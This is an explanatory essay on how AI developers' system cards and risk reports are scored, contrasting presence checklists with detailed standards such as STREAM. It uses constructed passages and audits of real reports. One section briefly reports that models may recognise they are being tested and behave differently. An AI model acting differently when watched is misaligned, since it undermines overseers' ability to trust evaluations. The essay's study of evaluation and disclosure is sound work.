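# Boilerplate in AI safety disclosures and the scores that reward it

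## What a presence indicator records and what boilerplate leaves out

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. In a risk report, a developer argues how much risk it believes its models pose and why it considers that risk acceptable. Developers began publishing both voluntarily, and some laws now require them. Outsiders often score these documents by checking whether required subjects appear. A document can earn most of the points without giving any numbers, thresholds or account of how the model was tested.

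The developer's own staff write most of a system card, sometimes with results from outside evaluators. According to Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, labs publish this material so that researchers, policymakers and others can inspect the evidence. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, add that people use evaluation results for deployment decisions, regulatory assessments and scientific claims about what models can do. The developer uses the results first. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on.

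Much of this depends on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer compares the results with a threshold, the result or capability level at which it says it will treat a model as dangerous or add safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a typical outcome from OpenAI's system card. OpenAI determined that both models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and said it had given them its strongest safeguards yet.

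Risk reports go through more procedure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, a risk report comes out every three to six months and covers all publicly deployed models together, along with some that only staff use. Anthropic's subject-matter experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The report is structured as an argument. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend) has eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

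### Two ways to score the same text

A presence indicator is a yes/no scoring item that a document meets by mentioning a required subject. An adequacy criterion also requires particular details, such as a sample size or a threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, illustrates the difference with two questions about a test's origins. "Does it describe how the test was developed?" is easy to answer with a vague sentence, but it is harder to be vague about whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

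The coverage score is the share of presence indicators that a document meets. Reuel and colleagues compute a similar score, the share of fields in their reporting scheme that have public documentation, and the median benchmark in their collection reaches 10.7%. A score that low is useful to know because nobody can interpret a blank field. The problem arises when every field has something in it.

Both of the following passages are constructed. They concern an imaginary model, and no developer wrote them.

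> **Passage A (constructed).** We tested the model for biological risk using state-of-the-art elicitation, and experts reviewed the results. The model fell below our threshold. We conclude that it does not pose a significant biological risk.

> **Passage B (constructed).** We gave the model 120 laboratory-troubleshooting questions and it answered 49 correctly (41%, 95% interval about 32 to 50). Practising virologists averaged 45% on the same questions. Before the first run, we set 60% as the score at which we would treat the model as dangerous. We removed its safeguards for the test, gave it web search and a code interpreter, and allowed 50,000 tokens per question. Dr Ana Reyes, a virologist from outside the company, read every answer and found six marked wrong that she would have accepted. We conclude that the model does not reach the level of biological risk at which we would add safeguards.

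(Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.)

| Subject | Presence indicator | A | B | Adequacy criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Mentions a test for biological risk | 1 | 1 | Gives the number of questions and the score with its uncertainty | 0 | 1 |
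| Elicitation | Mentions how testers drew out the model's ability | 1 | 1 | Gives the state of the safeguards, the tools and the token limit | 0 | 1 |
| Expert review | Mentions an expert reviewer | 1 | 1 | Names the reviewer and gives the finding | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold | Mentions a threshold | 1 | 1 | Gives its value and when the developer fixed it | 0 | 1 |
| Conclusion | Contains a conclusion about risk | 1 | 1 | Comes with a result, a threshold and an expert baseline to check it against | 0 | 1 |
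| Total | | 5 | 5 | | 0 | 5 |

Both passages score 100% on coverage. Passage A is an example of checkbox compliance because it meets each listed requirement in form but gives the reader little to judge by.

Graders can also award partial marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers' standing safety policies, and one of its criteria is whether the developer has justified that its elicitation matches what a real attacker would try. One framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but gave no evidence that these were enough and didn't relate them to any attacker's likely effort. It received 50%, whereas a presence indicator for elicitation would have given it full marks.

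### What the details are for

Passage B is longer, and length alone is no virtue. Each of its particulars answers a question that the bare score leaves open.

Take the number of questions first. For a proportion $\hat p$ of correct answers out of $n$, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 49 correct out of 120, this gives 41% plus or minus about 9 points, so the whole interval lies below the 60% threshold. Five correct out of 12 is almost the same percentage, but the interval runs from roughly 14% to 70% (the formula is crude for so few questions) and includes the threshold. "Below the threshold" would be true of both tests but would mean much less for the second. McCaslin and colleagues also want to know whether the developer ran the full test or a selection, since a selection of unusually hard questions would lower the score.

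The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling, treating the questions as a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones. It does not account for errors in the answer key, so the reviewer's finding matters. If Dr Reyes is right about the six answers, the score becomes 55 out of 120, or 46%, and the reader can see that this is still well short of 60%. Anthropic now advises developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their test settings, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026).

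A score also needs a comparison point. Virologists averaged 45%, which is inside the model's interval, so on these questions the model may be about as good as the experts. If they had averaged 90%, the model's 41% would look far behind. Whether the comparison is fair depends on who the experts were and how hard they tried. McCaslin and colleagues point out that poorly motivated participants produce an artificially low baseline, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. By that standard, even passage B is incomplete, because it omits how many virologists took part and how much time they had.

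A developer has to set the threshold before it sees the result, because otherwise it can always put the threshold a little above the score. Readers also need the threshold to interpret the numbers. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce one set of biology submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and that no submission had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed that the model had not crossed the next biology threshold, but complained that he could not tell what higher number would have crossed it.

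Anthropic's scaling policy says that the company cannot yet give highly specific advance detail about which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it relies on a reasoned case for safety instead. That is a fair description of a young science, and a bad threshold fixed early has little value. But it does not justify leaving out what would have changed the developer's mind. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report this at a minimum, and allow them to revise their interpretation later as long as they acknowledge the change.

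Elicitation is probably the hardest of these details to judge from outside. A low score can come from a weak model, from poor prompting, or from a safeguard that made the model refuse. In a sample results table that McCaslin and colleagues invented to show good reporting, the same model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra scaffolding (software that lets a model work in steps and call tools), higher limits and the best of five attempts. Those two figures lead to opposite conclusions against a threshold of 60%, yet a report could describe either setup as "state-of-the-art elicitation". Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the public evaluation results in their collection, which covers AI tests of every kind, lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

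### Boilerplate, specificity and informativeness

Boilerplate is wording so general that it would be equally true of another company or model. A quick way to check for it is to change the name at the top of the page, which would make passage B false but not passage A.

Specificity is the density of particulars in a text, such as names, amounts, dates and places. Passage A has none and passage B has about ten. Specificity is attractive as a measure because a program can count particulars, but some of them may be irrelevant. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) summarizes Google's model card for that model. The card names the chips and software used for training, neither of which bears on whether the model could help someone make a weapon. On red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, the card states that results "satisfied required launch thresholds." The accompanying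 safety report has 217 pages, but Mowshowitz often could not work out what its scores meant.

Informativeness is how far a passage should change a reader's estimate of the thing it describes. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{passage}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{passage}\mid\text{not dangerous})}.$$

To use invented figures, suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that developers would print passage A for 95% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones, because thresholds are private and elicitation is often weak. The ratio of 90% to 95% is about 0.95, so the passage lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to 19%. A reader with good independent reasons to trust the developer's testing would assume a much smaller ratio and learn more from the same words, but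 the extra information would come from what the reader already knew about the developer.

An informative passage need not be reassuring. Passage B could easily raise a reader's estimate of the risk, because the model is roughly level with practising virologists and the developer has set its threshold fifteen points above them. A reader could ask why a model should have to beat the experts before anyone treats it as dangerous. Passage B does not answer that question, but it includes the information a reader needs to raise it, which passage A does not.

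### Reported, reported well, tested well

A presence indicator records only whether an item appears in a document. It does not measure whether the developer reported the item well or whether the underlying test was any good, though these three questions are easy to confuse.

Real disclosures can include an argument that does not support its conclusion well. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, the first under version 3 of its scaling policy, has a section arguing that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development is very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section with access to some non-public material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. The risk, the argument and the conclusion would still all have counted as present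 on a checklist. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results, often strong ones, but usually do not explain why those results indicate safety.

The quality of a report doesn't show the quality of the test it describes. Passage A could be a lazy summary of the same test that passage B describes, and a developer could describe a worthless test in perfect detail. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can satisfy their standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided that readers have enough information to notice the flaws.

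Sometimes the flaw is in the inference from the test to the claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, observes that spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. Other flaws are harder to see in a written report. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discusses. In one study, OpenAI was surprised to find that models prone to a kind of test-related reasoning heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores had some value for ranking models but were less reliable as estimates of how often a model would misbehave. Details about question counts and token limits would not have revealed this problem.

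### When thin wording is justified

Developers have real reasons to leave things out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company has responded by giving a METR team access close to that of an employee and letting METR publish its own risk assessments. Similarly, McCaslin and colleagues do not mark a report down for omitting hazardous detail if the developer has shown that detail to an independent party and prints that party's statement about it.

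These reasons cover only part of passage A. The text of a virology question or a method for getting round a model's safeguards may be hazardous, but it is hard to see how the number of questions, the score or the threshold could help anyone build a weapon.

Anthropic's policy contains a usable test for when a risk report omits too much. A report is "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company's conclusions. The policy requires a full outside review of such a report if it also covers a model above a high threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review of any risk report, though that review may stay private. The company's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the trust judges whether a report is significantly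 redacted.

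## Item-by-item audits of system cards

An auditor can measure how informative a system card is by listing the details a careful reader would need and checking the account of each test for them. This is slow and requires judgment, but it directly examines what developers publish about dangerous capabilities. The most thorough list so far is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Two months later, three of them used it to grade reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

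### How STREAM works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Three cover the threat: who might misuse the model, how, and why the test is relevant. Nine cover how the test was built and marked, three cover elicitation, three the model's results, five the comparison point (usually human experts), and five the developer's conclusions.

Not all 28 criteria apply to every test, so the totals below vary. The developer has to describe whoever marks the answers, whether people or another AI model. A multiple-choice test needs neither, so only 19 criteria apply if it also has no human comparison group. For a test with one kind of marker and a human comparison group, 23 apply.

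The three lead authors each drafted the standard separately, building on a checklist that co-author Luca Righetti had written for companies' reports on weapons-related tests. They merged the drafts and asked 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. Five people then tried a near-final version on two recent reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. They also wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria.

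The standard is stricter than it looks because it counts only what is in the report itself. If the designers of a test published human scores in their own paper but the developer's report omits them, the developer gets no credit. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence in one place. The drawback is that a report can get a low grade for omitting information that is easy to find elsewhere.

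### Half a point and a full point

Each criterion is worth one point. A developer earns half a point by giving every detail STREAM lists as the "minimum", and the full point by also giving all or most of the details listed for "full credit". Extra details cannot make up for a missing minimum one. Criterion 3(iii), on elicitation methods, shows how demanding the requirements are.

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Added for the full point |
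|---|---|---|
| Prompts | How the testers prompted the model, in brief | How they designed the prompts, with examples where possible |
| Sampling | Whether they took one answer, the best of five, and so on | Settings such as temperature, which controls how much answers vary |
| Tools | Whether the model had any | A list of them |
| Scaffolding | Whether they used any | A short description |
| Fine-tuning | Whether they did any | The data or methods |
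| Resource limits | Nothing | The maximum time or number of tokens |

Constructed passage B from the previous section met the simple adequacy criterion for elicitation, but under STREAM it would score zero on criterion 3(iii) because it leaves out how the testers prompted the model, how many answers they sampled per question and whether they used scaffolding. Its token limit counts only toward the full point, and its safeguards fall under a separate criterion. Two more constructed passages would earn some credit.

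> **Half a point (constructed).** We asked the model each question once, with a short instruction to answer as a laboratory adviser. The model had web search and a code interpreter. We used no scaffolding or fine-tuning.

This constructed example earns the full point: "We asked the model each question once at temperature 1, with a short instruction to answer as a laboratory adviser. We chose the instruction after trying eight versions on 20 practice questions, and print it in the appendix. The model had web search and a code interpreter, and could use up to 50,000 tokens per question. We used no scaffolding or fine-tuning."

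Readers of the longer passage can object that eight versions is not many, since an attacker with a month to spare would try hundreds. They can't judge the shorter passage this way because it omits the number of instructions the testers tried.

The criterion on uncertainty, 4(ii), works in the same way. A developer gets half a point for reporting a confidence interval and its level, or another suitable measure of uncertainty. To get the full point, it must also say how many times it ran the whole test and give the figures in words, in a table or on a labelled graph, so that readers don't have to estimate them from the height of a bar. Models often answer the same question differently each time, so ten runs give a better estimate than one. Passage B gives an interval but not the number of runs, so it would get half a point.

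Criterion 1(ii) concerns results that would rule a capability in or out. A developer earns half a point for stating whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. The full point requires the scores that would count as strong evidence, the reason for choosing them, and whether they were chosen before or after the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because the test is easier than real laboratory work and science undergraduates reach 60%. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the ability. Because a test can be good at ruling a capability out but nearly useless for ruling it in, a developer that reports only "threshold: 60%" hasn't told the reader which conclusion the test can support.

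Passage B gives two of the three details for full credit. It includes the 60% threshold and when the developer set it, but not why the developer chose 60%. One rater could count two out of three as "most" and award the full point, while another could decide that the missing reason is the detail that matters.

Criterion 6(ii) covers what would have changed the developer's mind about its overall conclusion. STREAM gives a sample answer with five conditions, any three of which would have raised the model's risk rating. The conditions include beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

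### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to compare. All three reports predate STREAM, so the grades describe how the developers were already reporting their tests and cannot show whether they would have followed the standard.

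For most of the tests, two authors separately looked for every required detail, noted the passage that supplied it, gave a grade and wrote a short reason. All three authors then met to settle their differences, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. Because time was short, only one person made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, though all three reviewed it together.

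| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA (open-ended questions about laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best result for any test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result for any test | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Best example of each criterion from any of the reports | 16 of 23 | 70% |

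The last row describes a hypothetical report that Reed and colleagues assembled from the best treatment they found of each criterion, to see what developers had already shown to be possible. Readers of the actual reports generally had far less information.

Even for this imaginary best document, the headline figure depends on the bar. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met, another 8 were partly met and 7 were not met by any report. Counting everything at least partly met gives 70%. Counting only what was fully met gives 35%. STREAM's own half marks give

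$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.5}{23} = \frac{12}{23} \approx 52\%.$$

McCaslin and colleagues also have a stricter rule, under which a report must get full marks on every applicable criterion to count as giving outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny. Even the best document fails this rule. A journalist could accurately report any of these four verdicts.

The 70% figure reflects a strict standard, because "partly met" requires every detail on the minimum list. A count of bare mentions would probably be higher. For example, Reed and colleagues remark that many model reports give some basic information about elicitation, yet they put it among the seven criteria that no report met even in part. Under a presence indicator, a developer would have received credit for that information.

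Two more of the seven were example questions and a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained how different results would have combined into a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only that it publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than it expects.

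The lack of example questions matters most for private tests. The Claude Opus 4 report describes 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" that outsiders can't look up. Readers can't tell from the description whether the questions ask for facts or for plans, or whether a good answer is a sentence or a detailed procedure. Publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would clear up most of this, and it would do little to spoil the test because one question gives future models very little to memorize.

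Developers could have fixed several gaps by copying one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported results on some version of the same virology test. Google included labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic included human scores but no intervals. Google's chart of six tests compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to the chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

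The human experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so comparing their scores makes Gemini look better than it should. But the human scores were already public, so security cannot explain why Google left them out.

An outsider might apply the criteria differently from the three graders, who had helped write the standard and knew what each criterion was meant to catch. The main text of their paper does not report how often the two raters agreed, although STREAM asks developers to report this when people grade a test. Reed and colleagues say that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their assessments. If two of the criteria marked as partly met were changed to "not met", the 70% would fall to 61%. A few such changes would not close the large gap between the bars, but they might erase small differences between developers.

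Three reports from three months are also too few to establish an industry average. The authors chose unusually detailed reports, so the average was probably worse, though they had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed. They graded only benchmark tests, leaving out red-teaming and uplift studies (in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help). A company that relied mainly on an uplift study could therefore have a thin benchmark section but a reasonable case overall.

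### The same virology test in two formats

Some missing details could reverse a reader's impression of a result, and Reed and colleagues give an example from the o3 report. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that the newer model was no better at this kind of virology.

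When SecureBio later tested the two models in its recommended format, which requires a model to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The second format is harder partly because guessing is less likely to succeed. With four statements, a model that picks one at random has a 25% chance of being right, but a model that picks at random among all 16 combinations has about a 6% chance. With ten statements, the chances are 10% and 0.1%. Partial knowledge also helps more in the easier format, where a model can find the one right answer by eliminating the others. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may be close to the easier version's ceiling, where scores no longer distinguish good models from one another.

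This is a plausible explanation, but the numbers don't prove it. For two models with scores $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ on $n$ questions, an approximate 95% interval for the gap between them is

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)+\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}.$$

If the test had 350 questions, as OpenAI's current version does, the two scores of 59% are compatible with a true gap of about 7 points in either direction. The 9-point gap in the harder format has an interval from about 2 to 16, so the ranges overlap. The formula assumes that the two models' answers are independent, but both models faced the same questions, so the real intervals are probably narrower. OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. The change of format may well have revealed a real improvement, but some of the contrast could be chance. Even without the change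 of format, a confidence interval in the o3 report would have shown readers that the tie did not establish equal performance.

OpenAI did disclose in its report that it used single-select multiple choice, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. That disclosure would have satisfied a checklist item such as "states the answer format", but OpenAI did not warn readers how the format might affect the scores. It gave such a warning for ProtocolQA in the same report, where it explained that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

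STREAM tries to deal with such cases by requiring developers to give some details "where applicable", such as a departure from the test designer's method or signs that human participants were poorly motivated. But outsiders often cannot tell when a detail applies. If a developer doesn't mention unmotivated participants, perhaps everyone tried hard, or perhaps nobody checked. McCaslin and colleagues concede that graders will often miss poor compliance here and that it may not affect the score. An audit of this kind is therefore better at noticing when a report lacks details that every report should have than when it omits an unusual fact that would change the interpretation of one test.

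### Two system cards from mid-2026

Models and system cards have changed since these grades were given. Two newer cards illustrate current practice, though one test from each is far too few for a survey. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of the GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models for ChatGPT and includes a test made up of virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, includes a test in which the model designs sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. The table covers five details that a reader might want about each test.

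| Detail | OpenAI, virology troubleshooting | Anthropic, RNA sequence design |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Novices creating known biological threats | A well-resourced team developing new kinds of weapon |
| Version of the model | The August versions, which OpenAI keeps separate from the July ones | Several snapshots saved during training, and a version without harmlessness safeguards |
| Attempt to reach the model's ceiling | Maximum reasoning effort, with scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" | The highest score from any snapshot |
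| Human comparison | 36 virology experts, whom SecureBio recruited | 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology |
| Link to the conclusion | One of four tests, of which three were above "indicative thresholds" | Overall capability "broadly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8 |

Both cards include something on all five subjects, so both would score five out of five on presence indicators, though some entries are more useful than others.

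OpenAI has improved its account of this virology test on the points that Reed and colleagues criticized. The company now uses SecureBio's preferred format and says that the test has 350 questions with four to ten statements each, that a response earns credit only if it selects all the correct statements and no others, and that virologists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the questions. The audit may not have prompted these changes, since SecureBio had published its recommendations in the meantime.

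The disclosure is weaker on elicitation. In its general introduction to the capability tests, OpenAI says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant." On its own, that sentence would not earn half a point under STREAM, because it leaves out how the testers prompted the models, how they sampled answers and which tools they provided. OpenAI adds that its results are a lower bound and that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out further ability. This caveat is correct and newcomers should know it, but it is boilerplate because it applies equally to every other company's model.

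Anthropic gives a more definite rule, at least for choosing the score. It ran its biological tests on several snapshots and reports the highest result for each test. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's typical performance, but overstating a dangerous capability is more cautious than understating it. STREAM asks developers to say whether they have reported the most worrying score they obtained, and Anthropic mostly does so by stating this rule.

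In the final row of the table, OpenAI treats both models as "High" in biology because three of the four relevant tests were above its thresholds, but the passage that draws this conclusion does not say whether two would have been enough. The omission matters little here because OpenAI has already assumed that the models are dangerous at that level and added safeguards. The conclusion that the models fall short of the next level, "Critical", needs more support because it reassures readers. For that level, OpenAI reports that neither of two tests was above its threshold, although its overview lists three tests. One of the three may have no threshold, but readers have to work that out themselves.

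Anthropic says that if it already has the protections a threshold calls for, it may go into less detail about whether the model has crossed that threshold. This seems a sensible way to divide a reader's attention, but a checklist that gives every item equal weight cannot reflect it.

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5 does not cross the more serious biological threshold, largely by comparing it with Opus 4.8. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers accept each model because it resembles the last one, the absolute level of danger can rise gradually without anyone having to confront it. The RNA test also has a human comparison group, which gives readers a fixed reference point. Anthropic discloses that it ran no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials for this model because Sonnet 5 is less capable than models it had already assessed, which allows readers to dispute that decision.

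### Claims with less evidence behind them

Benchmark tests are the easy part of a system card to audit, since a reader at least knows that a benchmark should have a number of questions and a score. Developers also make broader claims, for instance that outside experts found no serious problem or that the overall risk is low. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, sort such claims into five types and list what is usually missing from each. (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference.)

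| Type of claim | What a reader would need | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most harmful requests | The requests, the judging and scoring rules, the model version | The requests, the raters' instructions, the reason for the threshold |
| Training reduced bad behavior | The training setup, the evaluation method, the original model | The reward model (which scores answers during training) and the evaluation method |
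| Outside red-teamers found no serious risk | The protocol, the threshold and its reason, the scope of the test | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| The model resists attempts to get round its safeguards | The attacks, the model's written principles, the scoring rules, the model version | The attacks and the scoring rules |
| Overall risk is low | The scope, the method, the scoring criteria, the raters' qualifications | A clear method, and any testers from outside the company |

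Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety reverses a norm in most of machine learning, where researchers expect more openness as the stakes of a claim rise. They call this an evidential inversion. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but a statement that a model poses low systemic risk often has no method that an outsider could trace. Their example is the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, which they regard as the most cooperative disclosure available at the time. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently, but outsiders still could not reproduce the claims about its safety.

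The taxonomy is useful as a list of things to look for, but it is weaker evidence of how often they are missing, because phrases such as "almost never" rest on the authors' judgment and on other people's work, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly score of developers' openness. The inversion also has a partly innocent explanation, since the most consequential tests are often about weapons, and their contents are the most dangerous to publish.

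Reuel and colleagues do give counts, although they cover AI benchmarks of all kinds. Where both the developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers gave none. The results come from a shared database, so some settings may have been lost when contributors entered the data. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether two testers got different scores because they used different prompts or because one of them made a mistake.

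Accounts of outside testing also lack detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the state of third-party assessment in December 2025, found that system cards sometimes refer to outside evaluators only in general terms, often omit their methods, and in some cases do not name evaluators who took part. Readers cannot ask an unnamed evaluator what it found. A system card with these gaps would still satisfy an indicator that checks only whether external testing is mentioned.

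### Details that only an outsider has seen

STREAM allows a developer to withhold hazardous details if it provides an attestation, which is a published statement from an independent body that has seen those details, such as a government AI security institute. The developer must confirm that it shared the specific information it withheld, and the statement must be about that information. A general endorsement of the company's safety work would not count. Reed and colleagues followed this rule in their audit and treated a withheld detail as present if the developer supplied such an attestation.

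Attestation is most useful when it covers elicitation, since the evidence that testers tried hard enough may consist of methods that an attacker would want. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish as much as they can about these methods and have a third party publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

A full mark normally means that readers can examine the detail themselves, but with an attestation it means that someone else has examined it for them. How much weight readers should give the attestation depends on how likely the reviewer would have been to refuse to sign if the testing had been poor. An attestation deserves a good deal of weight if it comes from an institute that read the prompts, ran some of its own and has refused to sign before. It deserves very little if it comes from a consultant who heard a summary over a video call, though either reviewer could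 write "we reviewed the developer's elicitation and found it adequate".

Brundage and colleagues give reasons to ask what kind of reviewer was involved. Most outside evaluators had only ordinary users' access and depended on the developer's goodwill for anything more, and sometimes for funding. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they looked at and what they published.

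The authors propose four levels of assurance to make these differences visible. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, reviewers rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. At the highest, reviewers could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. If an attestation stated its level, the reviewer's name and what the reviewer saw, readers would know how much trust it required.

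STREAM gives no credit for evidence that a developer will not show to anyone, even in confidence, but it does not require the developer to change its conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require the author to weaken the claim. Under their proposal, a researcher could mention such evidence in a conference paper as background but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. Conference reviewers can enforce this by rejecting the paper, but no reviewer can reject a system card, because developers publish their own.

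## Transparency indices that award points for presence

Grading one test against a standard like STREAM takes two careful readers and a meeting to settle their differences. That is too slow for comparing a dozen companies on everything from training data to carbon emissions, so transparency indices mostly use yes/no questions. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published three editions of one such index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since 2023. (A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many purposes.)

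*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company polices that use. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

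### How a company earns a point

Each participating company submits a report with an answer for every indicator. In 2025, seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted (30%) agreed to do this, down from 74% the year before, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The researchers wrote reports for another six companies from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

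Two researchers scored each indicator separately and discussed any disagreement. Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to correct mistakes, clarify answers or disclose something new. On average, companies updated their answers on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.71 points, while AI21 Labs's score rose by 19 points.

Each indicator has a one-line definition and longer notes on what would satisfy it. The table gives three indicators on risk and safeguards, each with an invented answer that would fit its definition.

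| Indicator | Condition in the definition | Short answer (constructed) | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks evaluation | The developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release | "Before release, the model scored 0.85 out of 1 on our test for harmful biological advice." | The number of questions, the elicitation and the threshold |
| External risk evaluation | The developer names the parties it contracted to evaluate risks | "We contracted Northgate Biosecurity to evaluate the model's risks." | What Northgate tested and what it found |
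| Mitigations efficacy | The developer measured and published the effect of safeguards added after the main training run | "Safety training raised refusals of harmful requests from 71% to 96%." | The requests, the judging rules and whether anyone tried to get round the safeguards |

The notes may require more than the definitions, so a strict scorer could reject some of these answers. But IBM's real answer on risk evaluation, as Wan and colleagues quote it, is not much fuller. IBM lists seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, one for each kind of harm, and says high scores are good. The quoted passage omits the number of questions, any threshold and any measure of uncertainty. Its scores are labelled Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, although the model being assessed was Granite 3.3. IBM may explain this elsewhere, but a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether 0.81 for leaking personal information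 is alarming.

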